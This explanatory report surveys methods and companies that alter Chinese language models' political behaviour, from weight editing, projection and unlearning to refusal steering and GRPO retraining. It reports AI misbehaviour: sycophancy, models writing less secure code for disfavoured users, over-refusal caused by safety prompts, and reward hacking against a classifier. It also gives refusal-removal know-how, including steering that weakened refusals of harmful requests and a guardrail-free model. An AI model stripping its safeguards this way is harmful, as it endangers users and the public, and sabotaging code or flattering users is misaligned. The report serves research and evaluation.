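Cao and colleagues made the edits more convincing by asking the edited model for evidence, adding it to the target answer and editing the model again. Llama's score on the main question rose to 1.64. Much of the evidence was false. For example, the model attributed statements on taxes to Harris's 2016 presidential campaign, but she did not run for president that year.

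Standard tests did not reveal the damage from this two-stage edit. Llama still scored 84.0% on a set of mathematics problems, and its scores on common-sense questions and fact-checking barely changed. But its score on other positions held by the same politician fell from 1.73 before any edit to 0.29.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) uses "locality" to mean that an edit stays within a small part of the weights, while Cao and colleagues use it to mean that the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same. A ROME edit can meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

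Changing a model's outlook through thousands of separate edits would be difficult, because repeated editing damages the model and the modifier would have to anticipate every subject and every direction of questioning. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites further tests in which edits worked less well when people asked natural questions, let the model answer freely or made edits one after another. Fact editing is much better suited to correcting a wrong date or name than to changing how a model talks about a government.

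### Projecting a direction out of the weights

Projection aims at a general trait, so it needs no list of facts. It takes a direction in the model's internal signals and makes its removal permanent by altering the matrices that write to the signal:

*W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W*

The columns of *V* are the directions to remove, each scaled to length one and at right angles to the others. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged.

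A two-dimensional example shows the calculation. Suppose the unwanted direction is *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and the original matrix produces the output (2, 1):

- The component of the output along *d* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
- That component, written as a vector, is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
- Subtracting it gives (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

The output now has no component along *d*, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Its length has fallen from about 2.24 to 1. If *d* carried anything useful besides the unwanted trait, the edit has removed that too.

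Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, used this formula to make models less toxic. The team, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Stanford and the University of Science and Technology of China, calls its method ProFS. It has three steps:

1. Record the model's signals for pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and subtract one from the other. Then remove the average non-toxic signal from the differences, because it carries common words and punctuation.
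2. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions along which a table of numbers varies most, and keep the first few.
3. Project those directions out of the second MLP matrix in every layer from the middle of the model upwards.

With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced toxicity in the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from 48% to 26.8%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, reduced it to 36.4% with 2,000 pairs. ProFS harmed fluency more than DPO did. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5 with ProFS and to 29.9 with DPO.

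The result depends on which directions the modifier removes. When Uppaal and colleagues did not remove the average signal, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. Someone measuring only toxicity would have preferred the broken model. The researchers also found that the first two directions were associated mostly with swear words, while the fourth was associated with words such as "nation", "globalization" and "empire". They removed only two directions from GPT-2. Removing four to reduce swearing might also have damaged how the model writes about politics.

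ProFS worked almost equally well when the researchers swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on half the pairs, because swapping a pair only reverses the sign of the difference and the calculation finds the same line either way. This tolerance of wrong labels is a strength, but it would be a limitation in politics. Given pairs of Democratic and Republican speeches, ProFS would find a partisan axis and remove both ends, so it could not move a model from one party towards the other. The result would not necessarily be neutral either, as Tam's attempt to remove a partisan direction showed.

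Projection can also leave some of the trait in place. ProFS edits only the MLPs, so attention heads and earlier layers can still write along the removed direction. Swear words are an easy target because they form a recognisable vocabulary, but state framing often uses the same words as an independent account and differs in what it leaves out.

A projection acts on every text the model processes. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes a narrower edit. Each column of the second MLP matrix is a fixed direction that one neuron adds to the signal in proportion to its activation. Editing that column therefore acts like a steering vector that applies only when the neuron is active. If a neuron responded only to questions about Taiwan, a modifier could change those answers without affecting others. Such a neuron is difficult to find, and sensitive topics may not each have one.

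### Side effects of methods that need no training

In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) at the German research centre CISPA call a method "training-free" only if it involves no gradient calculations. This excludes ROME, which searches for *v\** by gradient descent. ProFS qualifies, and is the only weight-editing method among the 27 papers they surveyed.

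Si and colleagues left ProFS out of their experiments because it mainly targets toxic content. They tested eight methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured each method's effects outside its target. The methods used prompts, activation steering or changes to how a model picks its next word, so the results are only indirect evidence about weight edits.

Safety prompts often had large side effects. One prompt raised Mistral 7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 67.5% to 99%. But the model's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 86.7% to 47%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.6% to 32.8%. Another prompt made the same model refuse every harmless request in a test for excessive caution.

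Steering is closer to weight editing, since it also uses directions that researchers compute from contrasting examples. One steering method used 1,000 pairs of examples from the bias test BBQ to reduce bias. It raised Mistral's accuracy on that test from 86.7% to 89.3%, but the quality of the model's open-ended answers fell from 8.2 to 5.1 out of 10, according to a judge model. With the same settings, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on BBQ fell from 83.7% to 72.6%, and its answer quality fell to 1.0, about the lowest possible grade.

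So a setting that works on one model may ruin another. ProFS probably has the same problem, because the modifier also has to choose layers and directions for each model. None of the methods or combinations that Si and colleagues tested improved safety, truthfulness and bias at the same time.

They also list auditability as an advantage of training-free methods, because an operator can log each change, undo it and compare versions. Outsiders benefit only if the operator publishes the log.

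### Subtracting one fine-tuned copy from another

Weight arithmetic takes the direction from the weights themselves. Fierro and Roger presented one version, contrastive weight steering, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. A modifier fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite. If *θ* stands for all the original weights, *θ₊* for the first copy and *θ₋* for the second, the new model is

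*θ′ = θ + α[(θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ)]*

The original weights cancel inside the brackets, which leaves *θ₊ − θ₋*. *α* sets the strength of the edit, and a negative value reverses its direction.

Subtracting the second copy removes the side effects of fine-tuning. Suppose both training sets consist of short answers, and learning to answer briefly raises a certain weight by 0.05. The behaviour being edited adds 0.01 in one copy and subtracts 0.01 in the other, so the weight rises by 0.06 in the first and 0.04 in the second. The difference is 0.02, which doesn't include the effect of the short answers.

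This works only if the behaviour is the sole difference between the two sets. That would be hard to achieve for partisan language, because speeches by Democrats and Republicans also differ in topic and style. The subtraction would keep those differences, and they would be carried into the new model. Adding several multiples of the result also assumes that a model's behaviour changes smoothly as its weights move along a straight line, which may hold only for small steps.

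Fierro and Roger tested the technique on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, they report that it reduced sycophancy, and that it often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than activation steering and gave stronger control before general abilities got worse. It also partly reversed sycophancy that had developed during fine-tuning for other tasks, while preserving the gains on those tasks. They also used it to make a model misaligned, so the method can amplify a bad trait as well as reduce one.

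Sycophancy is somewhat relevant to politics, because a sycophantic model may tell a conservative and a progressive different things. But reducing sycophancy makes a model's answers depend less on the user's opinion, which is different from giving the model a new opinion.

This method is only loosely "without retraining". The final step is simple arithmetic, but the modifier first has to run two small training jobs. The edit can also affect every weight that the fine-tuning changed, so it fails the test of staying in one identified place. It could do better on auditability, because if the modifier publishes both training sets, a reader can see which answers represented the desired behaviour and which its opposite, and can repeat the subtraction.

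### Unlearning a preference

Unlearning trains a model to be less likely to produce chosen text. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. It has no natural stopping point. When Li and colleagues applied it to their 40 facts in Llama 2, the model's score on the facts it should have kept fell from 0.82 to zero.

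*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BiasUnlearn, which adds several safeguards. It targets social stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. The researchers work at the University of Science and Technology of China and at a state laboratory run by People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper.

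The training program minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

*L = a₁L(forget) + a₂L(retain) + a₃L(stay close)*

The first term applies to stereotypical sentences. For each sentence it is

*−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p_new/p_old))*

where *p_old* and *p_new* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give the sentence, *β* is a setting, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With *β* = 1, the term is about 1.39 at the start, when the two probabilities are equal. It falls to 0.81 when the altered model gives the sentence half the original probability and to 0.19 at a tenth. There is less and less to gain from pushing further, which makes this safer than gradient ascent.

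The second term trains the model on the same sentences with the stereotype reversed. The third keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to those of the original model. To limit overcorrection, the program swaps the roles of the two sets of sentences if the model begins to prefer the reversed stereotypes for some type of bias. In practice, the method trains a LoRA adapter for a few hundred steps, so it is a form of fine-tuning.

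Liu and colleagues measured the result with StereoSet, a collection of paired sentences. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the stereotypical sentence, and the ideal is 50. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 67.7 to 51.7, while its language score, which measures how well it recognises meaningful sentences, fell by only 0.4 points. BiasEdit, a rival method based on model editing, also lowered this kind of stereotype score, but it reduced the language scores of the two larger models in the comparison by 14 to 26 points. Removing the second term, one of the safeguards, cut the language score from 93 to 58 in a test on a version of GPT-2.

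A score of 50 doesn't necessarily mean a model is fair, because a model that always preferred the stereotype for nurses and always reversed it for engineers could also average 50. A political version of the test would have the same flaw, since strongly left-wing answers on some questions and strongly right-wing answers on others can average out to the centre. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate related biases. Changing what a model associates with a religion may also change what it associates with an ethnic group.

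Their most useful result for people who modify models is that an adapter trained on one version of a model can work on another. They trained the adapter on the base version of Llama 3 and loaded it into the chat version, whose stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8 without any new training. They infer that pretraining embeds these biases and that later fine-tuning leaves them in place. If the same is true of a political leaning, one adapter might change it across a whole family of models.

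The same shortcut would probably not work on Qwen's preference for China in disputes between countries. Bladon and Bent could not distinguish the base model from neutral on those questions, so it would have little to unlearn before post-training. Someone who wanted to remove the preference would have to train the chat model instead and write new lists of sentences to forget and to keep. In writing them, they would decide which account of an event to treat as the bias and which as the correction. The training procedure would be the same if they swapped the two lists.

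## Which companies say they cut political restrictions out of the weights?

Multiverse Computing and Hirundo both say they removed political restrictions from Chinese models by changing the stored weights. CTGT makes similar claims about censorship, but the method it announced in 2025 changes a model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In its 2026 study, CTGT trained an American model that had no such restrictions to begin with.

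### Multiverse Computing: compression and "healing"

Multiverse Computing, whose main business is making models smaller, released DeepSeek R1 Slim in November 2025. It is a compressed version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1. According to Multiverse's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), the company removed more than 300 billion parameters, at least 45% of the total, and halved the memory the model needs. It also claims to have found and removed the "specific weights storing political topic restrictions".

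Multiverse compresses models with tensor networks, a technique physicists use to describe quantum systems, although it also runs on ordinary computers. You can see the basic idea with a single matrix:

1. Take the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the LoRA example, with its 16.8 million numbers. You can write it exactly as a sum of 4,096 simple tables, each of which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.
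2. Rank these tables by size and keep the largest 1,024.
3. Store only their columns and rows. That takes 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 numbers, or about 8.4 million, half as many as before.

A tensor network goes further by rearranging the matrix into a table with more than two dimensions and splitting that table into a chain of small linked ones. In Fierce Network's *Could quantum tech be a game changer for AI?*, Multiverse's chief technology officer, Sam Mugel, compares the company's process to pruning, or deleting weights that contribute little to a model's performance.

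This kind of compression makes the claim about "specific weights" hard to interpret. Dropping the smaller tables changes almost every number in the matrix, so comparing R1 Slim with the original would not reveal a small set of altered weights. Multiverse may mean that it traced the censorship to some of the simple tables rather than to individual numbers. It doesn't explain how it identified those parts, and elsewhere in the announcement it describes the parameters as "adjusted" rather than removed.

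After the removal, Multiverse put the model through an "extensive healing process across multiple GPUs" to restore its accuracy. In model compression, healing usually means a short round of further training. Multiverse's description is consistent with that, but the company does not say what the process involved or which texts it used. If those texts included candid answers about Chinese politics, the training itself may have lifted the restrictions, regardless of the earlier changes to the weights. Multiverse could test this by healing a second copy of the compressed model with the political weights left in, then asking both copies the same questions.

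Multiverse reports that extensive tests found no remaining political censorship in R1 Slim. It illustrates this with one answer from the original model and one from the altered model, but gives no rate of refusals or censored answers.

Multiverse Computing announced GLM 5.1 Uncensored and Qwen 3.6 27B Uncensored in July 2026. It says it tested them on an internal benchmark of sensitive questions, questions on Chinese politics and jailbreak samples, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It reports that both models now respond about as often as Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, which it considers uncensored by default. It also says its models still refuse harmful requests, which is what it means by "uncensored, not jailbroken".

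Both models also went through healing, and their general abilities changed little. The altered Qwen scored 79.47 on the coding test LiveCodeBench, down from 82.01, and 55.07 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, down from 58.53. GLM's TerminalBench score fell from 42 to 38, but its LiveCodeBench score rose from 25.60 to 30.16. Removing political restrictions has no obvious connection to better programming. The healing may have taught GLM something new, or the gain may be noise, since Multiverse doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs.

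Multiverse calls this work "responsible model restoration". It promises to document every step so that independent reviewers can reproduce it, but the announcements do not contain enough detail for anyone to reproduce the edits. It also promises to leave safety filters in place and to take full responsibility for how it develops and applies its technology. It has set up an ethics and safety committee, which it calls independent although some members come from inside the company. Calling the work "restoration" implies that an uncensored model existed underneath, which may not be true if the model learned the state's framing during pretraining.

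### What Multiverse's researchers have published

In December 2025, three Multiverse researchers described a method of their own in far more detail. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, use activation steering rather than a weight edit. They do not present it as the method behind the company's uncensored models, and they name avoiding changes to the weights as an advantage. The method works as follows:

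1. Give the model a set of sensitive prompts and a set of ordinary ones, and collect five answers to each. A judge model classifies every answer as a refusal or not. State propaganda, changes of subject and omissions all count as refusals.
2. Record the model's signals just before it answers. Average them separately for the prompts it refuses (*μ₁*) and the prompts it answers (*μ₂*).
3. Compute the direction *v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)* and scale it to length one.
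4. While the model writes, push its signals a small distance away from refusal in several layers at once.

*Σ* measures how the signals vary across the prompts the model answers, and *λ* is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives less weight to directions in which ordinary prompts differ a lot, much as ROME does with its table of keys. The version that worked best also gave more weight to clear-cut refusals.

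García-Ferrero and colleagues computed this direction from 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, including mathematics, code and everyday conversation. They tested three Qwen models on 340 separate prompts about Chinese politics and on 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse.

| Model | Political prompts refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% |
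| Qwen, 4 billion, reasoning | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, no reasoning | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% |

The largest model kept its safety refusals, but its score on engineering questions fell from 76.9% to 67.7%. The smaller models mostly kept their general abilities but became much less safe. The researchers suspect that a small model represents political and safety refusals in similar ways, so steering can't easily separate them.

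They count a 23.82% refusal rate as full removal because some of the 340 prompts involve inciting insurrection or other activities with severe legal consequences, and they had set 30% to 40% as a reasonable target. The percentage doesn't show whether the remaining refusals were the right ones, but it suggests that a modifier that reports almost no refusals on similar prompts may have removed some it meant to keep.

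The choice of ordinary prompts also affected safety. When the researchers used only general questions about China as the contrast, a simple difference of averages reduced political refusals in the 80-billion-parameter model to 33%, but the model then refused only 81% of harmful requests.

The same direction can add restrictions when its sign is reversed. This raised the 80-billion-parameter model's refusals of questions about world politics, such as the state of Britain's National Health Service, from 25% to as much as 72%, and modestly increased its refusals of general prompts. So a direction computed largely from Chinese political prompts also affects answers about other countries, and a modifier who uses it to remove Chinese censorship should check whether those answers have changed too.

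García-Ferrero and colleagues also found that the direction is spread across many of the numbers that make up the model's signal. The ten largest coordinates accounted for only 1.9% of its total magnitude. One direction can have thousands of non-zero coordinates, so this result is compatible with earlier work that found a single refusal direction, although García-Ferrero and colleagues see it as a challenge to that work. Projecting this direction out of a weight matrix would change nearly every number in it, not just a few responsible weights. Multiverse may have used another method for its products, and R1 and GLM may differ from Qwen.

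The paper measured refusals, including evasive answers, but not whether the new answers were true, although it found that Qwen contained a good deal of information about the topics it refused to discuss. The same limit applies to Multiverse's commercial models if they rely on a similar approach.

### Hirundo: from social bias to a "Westernized" Qwen

Hirundo sells unlearning, which it describes as making AI forget. Its first work on a DeepSeek model concerned stereotypes rather than censorship. In January 2025 it altered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and measured the effect with the bias test BBQ. Hirundo (2025) reported these bias rates:

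| Type of bias | Original Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek's version | After Hirundo's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 17% | 32.5% | 7.8% |
| Nationality | 29% | 50.3% | 15.3% |
| Gender | 25.6% | 39.3% | 13.2% |

All three rates ended below those of the original Llama, so the edit removed more than DeepSeek's training had added. Accuracy on a test of logical reasoning stayed at about 42.5%. These results do not show that the method works on political censorship, because a model could score well on BBQ and still produce answers denying that the camps in Xinjiang exist.

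Hirundo says the process takes under an hour with moderate computing power, but it treats the technology as proprietary. It published the altered weights on Hugging Face with a short model card that describes the improvement but not the method.

Hirundo's political project is a "Westernized" version of Qwen from October 2026. The company tested Qwen on 500 prompts covering 15 topics. Its chief executive, Ben Luria, told CBS News that on sensitive political prompts the original model produced "censorship, propaganda-aligned framing or political bias" 89.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the altered one. If those percentages cover all 500 prompts, the number of such answers fell from 449 to 14. Luria also said the altered model had largely kept its abilities in reasoning, coding, mathematics and following instructions.

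This measure is broader than a count of refusals because it includes slanted answers, but a single percentage for three faults doesn't show which of them Hirundo fixed. The percentage also depends on what the company counts as political bias. Luria described the aim as "realigning the model to Western standards", so an answer with a Western slant might pass as unbiased. His description is more open about the purpose than Multiverse's "technical neutrality", since it makes clear that Hirundo is choosing a new standard for the model.

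Hirundo's white paper, which the company shared with CBS News, describes the method as editing the weights rather than prompting the model to follow new rules. "Editing" could mean a direct calculation, a LoRA adapter or ordinary fine-tuning. Luria himself, explaining why the task is difficult, said that everything in a model is "entangled with a lot of other things", which makes it hard to pinpoint the neurons behind an unwanted behaviour. If he is right, it would be hard to make an edit that affects only political answers.

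CBS News reported that Hirundo was "set to publish" the Westernized model, but didn't name a download. The hosting company FriendliAI already lists a Hirundo adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, called *Qwen3.5-4B-restrictions-removed-lora*. The listing doesn't specify which restrictions Hirundo removed or how, and nothing in it connects the adapter to the model in the CBS report. The file format doesn't reveal the method either, because a LoRA adapter can hold either a trained change or a directly computed one.

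Hirundo's percentages also don't measure whether a model writes less secure code depending on who the code is for, which may matter more to companies than its answers about Tiananmen. The consultancy Booz Allen found that Qwen's code had 130% more security vulnerabilities when the prompt said the project was for the US government, according to CBS News. The security firm CrowdStrike similarly found 50% more vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's code when it was for an adversary of the Chinese government. A test of political questions can't show whether an edit removes this behaviour, worsens it or leaves it unchanged.

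### CTGT's 2025 method leaves the weights alone

CTGT developed its first method for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger model from the same series as the one Hirundo debiased. CTGT's Cyril Gorlla and Trevor Tuttle wrote that their framework "directly locates and modifies the internal features responsible for censorship", VentureBeat reported in 2025. Readers could easily mistake this for a description of a weight edit.

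The procedure is in fact activation steering. CTGT uses prompts likely to trigger censorship, such as questions about Tiananmen Square or how to get round a firewall, to find signals in the model and work out which behaviour each one controls, such as refusing or answering cautiously. Its software then strengthens or weakens those signals as the model writes. Gorlla and Tuttle state that "no weights are permanently changed" and present this as a benefit because an operator can switch the adjustment on and off or vary its strength.

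CTGT tested 100 sensitive queries. The original model answered 32% of them and the adjusted model answered 96%. CTGT said the remaining 4% involved extremely explicit content, so the queries were not all political. VentureBeat reported a claim that the method removes 100% of censorship, but the answer rate can't support that, because a model can answer a question and still give a censored answer. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that Frank tested would count as completely uncensored by its answer rate, although its answers closely followed the party line.

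According to VentureBeat, users can adjust the model's bias and also how strongly its safety features work. CTGT says this won't make the model reckless, especially if users remove only unnecessary censorship, but they decide which censorship is unnecessary.

### CTGT's 2026 study tested whether censorship spreads

In July 2026 CTGT published a study of a different problem, whether an American model picks up Chinese censorship when a Chinese model helps train it. The study used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as the student. Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, described the work on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

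The student worked through finance problems, and when it made a mistake, the teacher wrote a short hint at that point. The student then continued, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens (word fragments) of the corrected solution rather than on whole answers. For comparison, CTGT trained another copy of the student on hints the student model had written itself. None of the training material touched on topics sensitive in China.

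CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts to measure censorship. One pair has a prompt about the Great Leap Forward and another about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairing controls for a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four judge models (Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how faithfully it covered the facts. Their scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human ratings.

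CTGT subtracted the average score from 100 to get an avoidance score, and then compared the two halves of the pairs. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* gives the results:

| Model | Avoidance, China prompts | Avoidance, control prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with its own hints | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
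| GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

Gorlla wrote that every student stayed within one point of its original model, but in this table the gap for the student with DeepSeek's hints moved by 1.82 points. It moved away from the teacher's behaviour, so the discrepancy doesn't weaken the finding that censorship did not transfer.

CTGT did not undo any censorship in a Chinese model here, although the headline of Albergotti's Semafor article was that such censorship can be undone. GPT-OSS treated Chinese and other topics almost equally both before and after the training, and DeepSeek V4 Flash remained as restricted as before. The study is relevant to companies that want to learn from a Chinese model, but it does not show how to remove that model's restrictions.

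Several people on Hacker News objected that the result was obvious, since nobody would expect training on finance lessons to make a model evade questions about Tiananmen. Another replied that this was the point of the test. In experiments on subliminal learning, a teacher model that favored owls generated only number sequences, and a student trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but did not appear reliably between different ones. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS are different models, so CTGT tested a case in which transfer was unlikely. Gorlla says the company plans to try a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen, which would be a harder test.

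CTGT's earlier work shows how limited the finding is. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is also an American model trained with a Chinese teacher, but it answered only 32% of CTGT's sensitive queries. A likely explanation is that DeepSeek trained its distilled models on complete answers from R1, whereas CTGT used short hints about finance. A company that distils a Chinese model for general conversation is closer to DeepSeek's case, so it can't rely on CTGT's result. *R1dacted* (2025) tested how different ways of adding censored samples to the training data affect the transfer of censorship.

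## Who retrains Chinese models to answer political questions differently?

Perplexity, Microsoft, Lazarus AI and Nous Research have each retrained a Chinese model on new answers to political questions. All four used ordinary fine-tuning, so their projects differ mostly in which questions they trained on and where the new answers came from. Lazarus AI and Nous describe their methods in much more detail than Multiverse Computing or Hirundo do.

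### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

*An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* said in 2024 that the political alignment of Chinese models hadn't been "much of a practical concern". This was changing because 01.AI and Alibaba had released Yi and most of the Qwen 2 models under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use.

DeepSeek's R1 made the problem much more widely known in January 2025. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released an altered version on 18 February, as TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reported. It named the model R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Perplexity also argued that R1's handling of questions about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan made the model less useful in finance, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*.

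The company worked in four steps:

1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors.
2. Perplexity built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise those topics in several languages.
3. It ran the classifier on prompts from its own users, kept the ones the classifier flagged with high confidence, and included only those whose authors had given explicit permission. This produced 40,000 prompts.
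4. It collected factual answers to the prompts, with the reasoning behind them, and fine-tuned R1 on the result.

The last step matters most because the altered model learns its new political line from those answers. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity described finding accurate, well-reasoned answers as one of its biggest challenges but did not disclose where it got them. In *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?* on Hugging Face, Jefeng asked the company to publish the answers.

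Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and judge models estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. This test can detect remaining censorship, but it would not detect a slant against China.

In April 2025, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 retrained to reduce restrictions aligned with the Communist Party and to improve protections against harmful requests. The *MAI-DS-R1* model card lists about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from a dataset called Tulu 3, so about a quarter of the training examples dealt with safety.

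Microsoft used the original R1 to write the reasoning and the answers for both sets. A censored model can help train its uncensored successor if it gives good answers under some conditions, such as with a different prompt, and the developer keeps only those answers. If Microsoft got usable answers this way, R1 must already have contained many of the facts missing from its censored answers.

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of the training data. In a data summary updated in December 2025, Microsoft (2025) states that text is "not part of the training data", but the model card lists about 460,000 text examples. This is probably a mistake in filling out a form, but someone who read only the summary would not learn about the political retraining. The model has also become harder to test. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on that service has offered it since 12 December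 2025, so an outsider has to find another host or run the 671-billion-parameter model themselves.

### ReAligned-Qwen3.5: training against a classifier

Eric Hartford, the chief scientist of Lazarus AI, made ReAligned-Qwen3.5. He assumed that the relevant history is already in Qwen and that post-training keeps it out of the answers. The models come in several sizes. The 27-billion-parameter version dates from 3 March 2026, according to Featherless' *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-27B* (2026).

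Hartford generated prompts from a large list of sensitive topics. He put them to the original Qwen3.5 and discarded those it already answered acceptably. He then fine-tuned the model on direct, factual answers to the remaining prompts and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the better ones. This filtering improves on Perplexity's procedure. Perplexity's classifier recognised sensitive topics, so its 40,000 prompts may include questions that R1 already answered well.

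Lazarus AI used a different kind of classifier, which reads a question together with an answer. It estimates the probability that the answer is "China-biased" and the probability that it is "internationally contextualized". Hartford built it from Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, and trained all its weights on about 1.5 million samples. He reports an accuracy of 99.8%.

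The reinforcement learning uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DeepSeek had used GRPO to make R1 better at problems such as mathematics, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* describes. A simple rule can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no rule can check political framing, so Hartford uses the classifier instead.

For each prompt, GRPO works as follows:

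1. The model writes a group of answers, for example four.
2. The program gives each answer a reward *r*.
3. It compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)*

4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive *A* become more likely and answers with a negative *A* become less likely.

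Suppose the four rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.27, so the values of *A* are about 1.46, 0.37, −0.73 and −1.10. The program strengthens the first answer most and weakens the last one most.

To prevent large jumps, the standard version of GRPO maximises the average over all tokens of

*min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β · KL*

where *ρ* is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps *ρ* within the stated limits. With *ε* = 0.2, once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further in the same update gains nothing. *KL* measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a reference copy, and *β* sets the penalty for moving.

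GRPO compares answers only with others in the same group. If all four repeat the official line, it still reinforces the highest-scoring one. If all four get the same reward, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. It therefore helps to fine-tune first, so that the model is more likely to produce some good answers for GRPO to reward.

Hartford's reward has four components:

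- The classifier reward is higher for answers that the classifier considers internationally contextualised.
- The safety reward is for refusing "genuinely harmful, non-political requests".
- A penalty applies to formulaic, low-quality AI writing.
- The coherence reward is for consistent language of good quality.

The model card doesn't say how the reward components are weighted, although the weights decide what happens when components conflict. The safety reward covers only harmful requests that aren't political, which leaves out requests that are both harmful and political, such as one for help planning an armed uprising. García-Ferrero and colleagues counted refusals of such requests as correct when they tested Qwen.

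The safety reward is also optional. Lazarus AI used similar techniques to build UnCut, deliberately leaving out policy guardrails, and offers the model to selected companies and governments.

Hartford calls the target for ReAligned "International Institutional Consensus", meaning answers based on the public historical record, the international press, the work of human rights groups, the views most scholars share, and open debate. He says this isn't any single government's position, but acknowledges that all alignment choices involve values. The definition gives fairly clear guidance on the Tiananmen killings. It is less helpful on Taiwan's sovereignty, because most governments don't formally recognise Taiwan as a state, while much international reporting treats it as a self-governing democracy.

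In practice, the classifier's training labels define the consensus. The classifier only distinguishes Chinese state framing from international framing, so it has no category for an answer that exaggerates a death toll or repeats a US government position. It could well reward such an answer, which would help explain why Lazarus AI warns of overcorrection toward Western institutions.

Lazarus AI reports that its overall bias score fell from 84.2% for the original Qwen3.5 to 4.1% for ReAligned. The score is the plain average of three categories:

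| Category | Original Qwen3.5 | ReAligned |
|---|---|---|
| Hard censorship | 98.1% | 5.2% |
| Soft censorship | 81.4% | 3.8% |
| Situational censorship | 73.1% | 3.3% |

It isn't clear which model these numbers describe. The pages for the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions list the same overall scores, but models that differ so much in size are unlikely to score exactly the same. The model card also doesn't identify who or what scored the answers.

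If Hartford used the same classifier to score the trained model, the result would be much weaker evidence. The classifier had already chosen the training prompts and rewarded the answers, so any kind of bias it can't detect would be missing from both the training and the score. Its 99.8% accuracy doesn't remove this problem, because reinforcement learning favours any answer that earns a high reward, including those the classifier rewards by mistake, and such answers can become more common during training. Hartford recommends additional human evaluation for this reason.

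### Arete-27B: training on another model's answers

Nous Research released Arete-27B on 6 November 2026. The company says in *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) that it chose to retrain Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B because the model was the best-performing one people could run locally, and because the model often refused or deflected sensitive questions or gave the Communist Party's account.

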